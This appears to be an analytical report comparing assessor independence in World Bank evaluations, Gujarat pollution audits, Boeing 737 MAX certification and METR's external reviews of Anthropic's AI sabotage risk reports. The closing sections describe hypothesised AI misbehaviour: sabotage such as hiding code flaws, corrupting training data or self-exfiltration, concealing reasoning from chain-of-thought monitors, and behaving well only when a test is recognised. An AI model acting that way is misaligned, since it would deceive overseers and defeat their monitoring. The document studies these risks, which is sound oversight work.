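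The problem may be hard to solve within a single report. The Bank's evaluation system is based on the assumption that the same work can hold people accountable and help them learn. The Independent Review Panel's *External Review of the Independent Evaluation Group of the World Bank Group* (2022) found that this was not happening, and that the two aims needed separate processes. This is plausible, because people who expect a grade have a reason to argue for a good one, even when they would learn more by examining what went wrong.

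### The dispute over follow-up

The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) also evaluates whole areas of the Bank Group's work and makes recommendations, which managers are free to reject. If managers agree with one, they write an action plan, and both they and IEG rate the plan's progress every year for four years. In its 2017 results report, IEG rated 20% of the plans in their fourth year as complete, 52% as high or complete, and over 90% as substantial or above. Only 44 recommendations had reached that stage, so about nine were complete.

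*World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* (Edwards, 2018) describes how the two sides interpreted these figures at the report's launch. Caroline Heider, who led IEG, said there was a lot more to do. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, denied that managers failed to take recommendations seriously, and told Heider that "you choose to take 'substantial' as negative".

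Much of this disagreement comes from the scale. The Independent Evaluation Group's *WBG Management's Follow-Up to IEG Major Evaluations* defines "complete" as the whole plan, "high" as at least 90% of it and "substantial" as more than half. The 20% figure is harsh because it excludes plans that were nearly finished, while the 90% figure is generous because it includes some that were only just over half done. The fairest summary is probably that, after four years, managers had finished or nearly finished about half of the plans they had written for themselves.

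Managers also reported progress before the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) could see it. In the first year they rated 59% of plans substantial or above, while IEG rated 30% that highly. IEG's *Implementation Progress I Types of IEG Recommendations* notes that the two sets of ratings were much closer by the end of the four years. One would expect this pattern if managers were counting work that they were confident of finishing later.

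A more serious problem is that all of these ratings measure progress against the managers' own plans. IEG used to rate whether the Bank had adopted its recommendations, but in 2011 the two sides agreed to rate the action plans instead, so that it would be clear what managers had promised. Managers do not need IEG's approval for these plans, and the board does not discuss them. IEG found that many plans on environmental matters were not ambitious enough to achieve what it had recommended. Edwards reports that five of them called for workshops or training, which in four cases never took place. Managers could also complete a plan in full and leave the original problem largely unaddressed.

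In their written reply, managers pointed out that the share rated substantial or above had risen from 72% the year before. They said that a plan had to be achievable within four years, and that some recommendations implied changes in budgets or priorities that no action plan could settle. They also complained that the process was rigid and produced too many commitments, with nearly 300 actions under way for 146 recommendations. Georgieva blamed the number of recommendations, and Heider replied that managers had chosen the number of actions. The complaint about rigidity is fair, since a plan can become pointless when circumstances change, but it doesn't explain why some plans were too weak from the start.

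Only the board can hold managers to their plans. Otaviano Canuto, who chaired its committee on development effectiveness, told Edwards that the board would "keep its eyes open" but could not follow the smaller details. Four years later, the Independent Review Panel noted that the committee's chair serves for only two years and its members change often. An action plan could therefore still be under way after the people who were supposed to check on it had left the committee.

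## Pollution audits in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the auditor

A World Bank desk review cannot show how often a project's rating is wrong, because nobody involved measures the results again. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists had a second team measure pollution again at factories whose auditors had just reported on it. They also changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories, which they picked at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment and its results.

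Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor every year, and the auditor was a private firm for most of the smaller plants. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what came out of the chimney and the waste pipe, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

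The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors needed technical degrees and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Plants still shopped for lenient auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, including laboratory tests, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also told the study's funder, in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not make a profit from accurate reports.

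Regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. The board gave the reports only a cursory review, and factory owners sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. For 2009 and 2010 the researchers put 233 of the plants into a reformed system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before.

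In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. The plant could no longer dismiss the auditor or withhold the fee over a bad report.

Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew their readings could be checked, but in 2009 they faced no stated penalty for inaccurate ones.

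In 2010 the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

(auditor's reading − college's reading) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how widely they vary. If an auditor reported 100, the college measured 160 and *s* was 120, the score would be −0.5, meaning that the auditor had reported too little pollution by half a standard deviation. The researchers averaged the scores for water and for air, and then averaged those two figures. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

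Near the end of 2010, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know about the checks, which had no effect on their pay. The researchers chose these plants partly to cover audit firms that worked in both systems, so the sample may not be typical of all 240 plants.

### Readings just below the limit

The false reporting is clearest in the readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, which the law limits to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that hired their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% exceeded it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit.

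The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, but the colleges' readings did not. Such a cluster could arise without fraud if plants cleaned their smoke only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had chosen a limit that most plants could just meet, but then the colleges would have found it too. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please clients had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many auditors had probably written down a figure just inside the limit without taking a measurement.

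Advance notice could account for some of the gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have switched on their filters for the day, whereas the colleges came unannounced. But advance notice would not explain why the readings fell so often into the same narrow band. It would not explain the effect of the reform either, because plants in the reformed system also knew the audit date.

The table covers eight air and water pollutants. The bottom row comes from adding up the study's regression estimates, so its percentages are approximate.

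| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings within the limit | Colleges' readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| The researchers | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16 to 31), or 81%, but did not eliminate them. For soot and dust, 39% of auditors' readings in the reformed system still fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

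Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to account for differences between plants that filed and plants that didn't, the estimated effect fell to 19 points, which is still large.

Nine audit firms worked in both systems in 2009, and 15 did in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned it than when a plant had hired it. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Comparing each firm's readings with the colleges' shows a difference in the same direction, but this comparison uses far fewer observations and the difference could be due to chance.

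### Which plants cut their pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured again at plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research network to which the economists belong, reports this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. That somewhat overstates the result for air, where the measured fall was small enough to be due to chance.

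The average also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants among those that hired their own auditors. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was barely distinguishable from zero. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had histories of violations and other high readings. Their argument is reasonable, but the evidence that pollution fell is considerably weaker than the evidence that auditors became more truthful.

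Few plants moved from breaking the law to obeying it. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The cuts in pollution came mostly from plants far above the limit, probably because the board was most likely to punish them once auditors began to report truthfully. The board threatened closure or ordered the electricity cut off in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found it above ten times the limit.

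Duflo and colleagues also tested whether more inspections would reduce pollution. They report in preliminary results that retired board staff raised inspections at randomly chosen plants from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The board cited those plants for violations more than twice as often, but it did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties. Pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. These results suggest that finding more violations achieves little if the regulator rarely imposes a serious penalty, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

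### Why the effect of payment is unknown

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditor. The researchers had too few plants to test each reform separately, so they introduced the reforms together. They also doubted that the reforms would work alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, even if the fee came from a pool. A randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to skip laboratory tests that the fee didn't cover, and a well-paid auditor could skip them and keep the money if nobody checked.

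The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Auditors' readings in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.44), while readings at the other plants stayed roughly flat. However, every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for the bonus at once. To explain the scoring formula, the researchers had also applied it to the auditors' 2009 readings, and some auditors may have improved because they learned how inaccurate they had been.

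The evidence that repeat checks helped is more tentative. Under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if a college had recently checked one of their plants, probably because they realised that someone might check the others.

### Audits in global supply chains

Many companies send private auditors to check their suppliers' factories for violations of a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what influences these auditors. In a later summary with the same title, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) report analysing nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

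This set of audits is much larger and more varied than Gujarat's, but the payer was not assigned at random. Buyers may pay for audits of suppliers they already distrust, and suppliers may pay when they expect to pass. Either would produce the same pattern even if every auditor were honest. The study also had no repeat inspections to show which violations the auditors had missed. On its own, the result is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of who pays, but it is more credible alongside an experiment in which the same firms changed their reports when their incentives changed.

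Auditors also recorded fewer violations when they had less experience or training, and when their team was all male or had visited the supplier before. The last result could mean that auditors grow lenient with people they know, or that suppliers had fixed the problems found on the earlier visit.

### Judgements that are harder to check

The accuracy bonus would probably work poorly for judgements such as a World Bank outcome rating or a chief information officer's rating of a project's risk. Gujarat's reform relied on repeatable measurements, where a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later and expect roughly the same number. These ratings can't be checked that way. Another assessor could offer a second opinion, but a bonus for matching it would reward auditors for guessing what a colleague will think.

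Random assignment and fixed fees do not depend on an agreed right answer, so they are more promising in other fields, perhaps including outside assessment of AI companies. But they require enough auditors who can do the same job. Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and suggest that assignments in such fields might have to last longer than a year. The benefit might also be smaller elsewhere, because Gujarat's audits were so unreliable before the change. An audit firm with a valuable reputation has more reason to be honest even when the client pays.

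The reform was fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper measurement added about $400 per plant per year and repeat checks about $180. In the published article, they put the total cost, including some of what plants spent on cleaning up, at about $1,300 per plant, and the value of the lower pollution at $7,300. The benefit is very uncertain because they based it on what China and Colombia charge polluters and had incomplete data on the plants' costs. In their report to the funder, they accept that the reform may have produced no net benefit to society.

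### From the experiment to the law

3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study, reports that in 2012 the pollution board's leaders approved random assignment, a set fee and repeat checks by academic auditors, and that the board introduced the changes in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither the plant nor the regulator can choose the auditor. Plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed, so they cannot reward a favourable report with a higher fee.

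J-PAL reports no measurements of the auditors' accuracy since the change. This gap matters because the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that auditors and the people who check them might eventually collude. Gujarat has since installed devices that send the board live readings of soot and dust. These reduce the need to trust an auditor's visit, provided that someone checks the devices.

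India adopted random assignment of auditors nationally in August 2025. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), require it for audits of individual projects and forbid auditors to have family or financial ties to the companies they audit. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and also allow auditors to take on work at a company's request. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) describes this as hiring auditors for "self-compliance purposes" and reports that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence.

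It is unclear how a company's request fits with random assignment. Auditors working for the government may enter the site, take samples and see relevant documents, but the rule granting this right does not mention auditors working for the company. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. If the guidelines let companies choose their auditors and negotiate the fee, those audits will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's had before the reform.

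## The Boeing 737 MAX: safety assessors employed by the manufacturer

Gujarat's factories hired outside firms to audit them, but in American aviation the aircraft manufacturer's own employees carry out many of the government's safety checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can use it, authorises them to do this under a system called delegated certification. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

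The fullest account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff spent 18 months on it, received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen formal interviews. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report alone, and its judgements are harsh, but it draws heavily on Boeing's own emails and on two other investigations. The inspector general of the Transportation Department, which oversees the FAA, conducted one. An international panel conducted the other and published it as the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA's head of aviation safety set up the panel to examine his own agency's work, and its members came from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities.

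### Who appointed and paid the assessors

An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design meets the FAA's standards, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA can delegate that finding to an employee of the manufacturer. In a simple case, one Boeing engineer writes a safety analysis and another, acting as the FAA's authorised representative, approves it.

The FAA has delegated work like this for more than 50 years, but it changed the terms in 2005. Until then it had appointed individual engineers, some of them company employees, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The new programme, Organization Designation Authorization, allowed it to authorise a whole company, and an experienced company could appoint its own representatives. Boeing appointed about 1,500, paid their salaries and had its own managers supervise them.

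Boeing's managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. The FAA partly intended this, because it wanted its specialists to receive fewer enquiries. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that engineers used to know they would "lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought that check no longer existed.

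The FAA was supposed to keep direct control of designs that were new or critical to safety. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. That is about one engineer for every 60 Boeing employees acting as FAA representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work. The FAA could dismiss a representative who performed badly, but it seldom did, and the process could take years.

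In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing (32%). By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). Some increase is reasonable as a project goes on, because the regulator learns which parts of the design are routine, but this delegation works only if the regulator knows when a part stops being routine.

### How the software became more powerful

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engine thrust could pitch the nose up further, with a risk of stalling. In one required FAA test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have increased smoothly.

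Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

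Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilot could turn it off by pulling back on the stick.

At first, MCAS on the 737 MAX worked only at high speed and in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, about a year before certification, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS work at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

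### Which assessors knew

Boeing's hazard assessment relied on pilots reacting quickly to an unintended activation of MCAS, so it did not rate one as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. Boeing had observed a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in an internal document in 2015 and repeated it in later revisions until 2018. Several of its authorised representatives knew about the test, but none of them told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

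Representatives also asked some of the right questions. In December 2015 one asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor's data were wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. The same month, after a test pilot struggled with repeated MCAS activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Boeing made minor adjustments, and nobody passed these concerns to the FAA.

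FAA test pilots in Seattle learned of the redesign in 2016 because it affected flight tests they took part in, but they did not tell other offices. The office overseeing Boeing and the group that decided what training pilots needed learned of it only after the first crash. About three hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an official in the training group to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official agreed without knowing that MCAS had just become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew.

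The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

Boeing denies hiding anything. Its lawyer told the committee that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. Boeing also said it had told the FAA several times about the change to lower speeds. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information. They disagree over whether Boeing presented it in a way that let the FAA see its importance, and on this point the evidence is against Boeing. Minutes from 2013 record employees' concern that calling MCAS a new function might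 mean a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorised representative approved the plan. Boeing also failed to update the certification plans after the redesign.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA staff who understood MCAS would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a document the agency uses to examine particular design features. The panel thought this would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The FAA had 88 issue papers for the 737 MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The panel was judging with hindsight, but its conclusion is plausible because it asked only whether the FAA's usual procedure would have caught the problem.

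### Evidence of pressure

In November 2016, near the end of the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. More than 520 replied, and 39% of them said they had perceived undue pressure. Of those, 80% had perceived it more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for Boeing and the FAA at once. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee.

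If Boeing had about 1,500 representatives at the time, only about a third answered the survey, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer. The survey measured perceived pressure and did not show that anyone had approved an unsafe design because of it. It also covered Boeing's representatives generally, so it can't show how many of those working on MCAS felt pressured. But even if none of the non-respondents had felt pressure, about 200 of the 1,500 representatives had, or roughly one in seven, which is a lot for people who make decisions on a regulator's behalf.

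When asked about the survey, Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That is not very reassuring if more than a quarter worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA's actions also suggest that the problem was real. In November 2018 it opened a formal case, unconnected with the first crash, against Boeing over undue pressure on representatives. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA did not accept the reply. By mid-2020 the FAA had sent Boeing two further letters of investigation about possible pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure, as AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports.

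None of this evidence shows how much Boeing's control over the representatives' pay and careers changed their decisions. The Gujarat experiment gives better evidence that auditors respond to incentives, although it changed several incentives at once. The MAX record shows how an assessor can fail without making a false statement. Gujarat's auditors falsified readings, but the representatives who kept quiet about the ten-second test only had to take a narrow view of what they were required to report.

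### The case for delegation

The main argument for delegation is that the necessary expertise is scarce and mostly held by the manufacturers. The FAA could not have replaced 1,500 Boeing representatives with its 24 engineers, and new recruits would have known the aircraft less well than the people who designed it. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

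The investigations partly support this argument. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports the international panel's view that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. The people who asked about the single sensor and the repeated activations worked at Boeing, and an outside assessor who knew less about the design might not have thought to ask. Their questions did not help because colleagues could dismiss them and nobody had to report them to the FAA.

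US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a period with more than ten million US commercial flights a year. Supporters of delegation can also cite this record, which is good evidence that the aviation system as a whole was safe but much weaker evidence for the 2005 programme. The programme came fully into use only in 2009, and many of the aircraft flying in those years had been certified before then. Accident rates also depend on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. The FAA certified Boeing's 787 under the new programme in 2011. In January 2013 the aircraft had two incidents of battery fire or smoke, and the FAA grounded it.

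Government employees also failed, so ending delegation might not solve the problem. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign of MCAS but did not pass it on. FAA managers also overruled their own engineers on safety questions, including Boeing's removal of some lightning protection from the 787. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only 25% of those invited replied, so this figure should be treated with the same caution as Boeing's. It still suggests that a manufacturer can put pressure on assessors it does not employ.

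Boeing and the FAA seem mostly to have followed the rules, which is another difficulty for critics of delegation. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published in February 2021, found that both had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An unfinished FAA review from early 2019 had reached a similar result, identifying gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". The House committee took this as proof that the regulations themselves were defective. That is persuasive, because a rule that lets an assessor withhold a test result labelled "catastrophic" is bad whoever employs the assessor.

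The evidence therefore supports using the manufacturer's engineers to examine a design, but not letting the manufacturer decide which of the engineers' doubts reach the regulator. It also suggests that a regulator that delegates needs enough staff to notice when a familiar feature has changed. The FAA's unions made a similar point in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the 737 MAX. They warned that checks made after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own compliance correctly. Although the unions had an interest in more jobs for FAA engineers, they were right on this point.

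### Protecting the assessors

The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how, after the crashes, the agency brought in a separate team of experts to examine Boeing's redesign of MCAS. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors. Making the people who had assessed the software more independent was harder than fixing it. The inspector general's audit found that Boeing's arrangements "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent" (ODA stands for Organization Designation Authorization), according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA agreed with all 14 of the audit's recommendations. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the auditors thought much work remained even after the changes the FAA had already made.

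By then, Congress had passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which requires the FAA to approve new representatives chosen by aircraft manufacturers. The Act prohibits supervisors at companies that build large aircraft from interfering with representatives' work, and allows the FAA to fine supervisors who do. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about safety-critical systems that act without a pilot's command, including how they can fail. This disclosure requirement deals most directly with what went wrong with MCAS, because a representative no longer has to decide whether such information is worth passing on.

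The ban on interference will deter managers only if they expect the FAA to enforce it. GAO found that enforcement actions by the FAA's certification office fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019, after the agency began to favour counselling and training over penalties. In February 2022, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), who had led the House investigation, complained to the inspector general that the FAA was still reluctant to consider civil enforcement against Boeing over the 737 MAX.

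The 2020 law also called for a panel of experts to review how manufacturers used their delegated authority. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, leaving fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, it found that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The FAA approves representatives, but Boeing still decides how their careers progress.

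In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, which is separate from approving a design. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Under the new arrangement, Boeing's representatives and the FAA's inspectors issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

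This schedule could provide the comparison that the MAX investigations lacked. If the FAA's inspectors regularly found more defects in their weeks than Boeing's representatives found in theirs, on similar aircraft from the same factory, the most likely explanation would be that the representatives were more lenient. However, Boeing knows in advance whose week it is and could prepare its aircraft more carefully for the FAA's inspectors.

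## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, writes reports on the risks its models pose. It has invited Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an outside organisation it does not pay, to review several of these reports. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do and how they might cause serious harm. This arrangement is almost the reverse of the one at Boeing, where the company's representatives had inside knowledge of the 737 MAX but Boeing controlled their pay and careers.

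METR is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Featured Research* adds that it accepts no compensation for assessing risk, but that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens. (A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token.) METR therefore lacks the incentive of Gujarat's auditors, who lost business if they reported too much pollution. It still has a weaker incentive to be lenient, because it can see a company's internal evidence only with the company's permission, and a company embarrassed by one review may not allow another.

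A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its AI systems pose and why. Nobody can directly verify a company's prediction that a catastrophe will not happen, so METR has to check whether the facts in the argument are true and whether the conclusion follows from them.

### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic's first risk report, a pilot from the summer of 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own because it has aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic considered nine ways sabotage could lead to a later catastrophe, such as a model hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic concluded the risk was very low but not negligible.

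Anthropic supported this conclusion by claiming that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. These claims support one another less than they seem to, because much of the evidence for the third came from behavioural tests, which are informative only if the model was not concealing anything.

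METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that lasted about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, a critical review by one of its own teams, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that METR could get the model to perform about as well as Anthropic's own staff.

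METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, which is mildly reassuring at best.

The checklist was more useful for exposing a mistake. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and behave just as badly. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence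 that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

Anthropic seems to have believed its first answer, so this was probably an honest error, like those in the hospital's count of fire doors. A desk review would most likely have repeated it. But METR depended on Anthropic for both investigations, and it could not directly verify some other figures, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

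### What METR concluded about the pilot

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether a model needs to reason in writing to deceive. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly hide a deceptive motive without planning to do so in its written reasoning. METR thought that hiding one might be simple enough for the model to do by habit, especially if training had rewarded it.

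METR had a similar worry about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it, much as a factory in Gujarat could switch on its filters when it knew the auditor was coming. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. If so, good behaviour in Anthropic's tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

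METR still accepted the conclusion, because it considered Opus 4 too limited to be dangerous and had experience with earlier models. That basis is reasonable for Opus 4 but weakens as models become more capable. METR seems to have expected this, since it recommended that Anthropic develop harder tests, measure how well its monitors catch misbehaving models, and put more effort into recording incidents. Better recording matters because a report of no worrying incidents is weak evidence unless the company has looked hard for them.

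The published review also contains less criticism than METR originally made. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists three significant and nine minor. Anthropic fixed many of the problems in between, although METR also found some new ones. Defense Department auditors similarly saw managers correct faults before an audit report came out. Such early fixes are good for the programme, but they make the self-report look as if it had been better from the start.

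Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions publicly. METR found them relatively small and mostly technical, and thought they reasonably balanced the company's commercial interests against the public's interest in knowing. Anthropic had marked each redaction in the text, which let METR confirm that nothing was missing elsewhere. When METR said readers needed to know more about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, Anthropic added a summary.

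Because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could read the review before publication, but it made no changes. METR said both sides informally understood that Anthropic would check only for confidential information. METR relied largely on Anthropic's goodwill for its freedom to publish findings the company disliked, a freedom that federal law gives GAO when it reviews agencies.

### Two reviews of a changing report

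Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed it on 12 March, having again seen an unredacted version. The main disagreement was once more about evaluation awareness.

METR had some evidence of its own as well as what Anthropic told it. Among its evidence, the full review (METR, 2026) lists METR's measurement of Opus 4.6's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. It also lists preliminary results from several tests that METR had not yet released. This makes the review more like the work of Gujarat's engineering colleges than a World Bank desk review, at least on what the model could do. METR had less independent evidence about how Anthropic trained and monitored the model.

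METR published two versions of this review, with an appendix explaining how they differed. One assessed the report Anthropic released in February, and the other assessed a revised draft METR received on 3 March. Publishing both avoids the problem with the pilot, because readers can see which criticisms Anthropic dealt with. The drawback is that METR was vouching for a text the public could not yet read. METR promised a further review if the published revision differed from the draft in ways that mattered.

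### A conclusion without enough evidence

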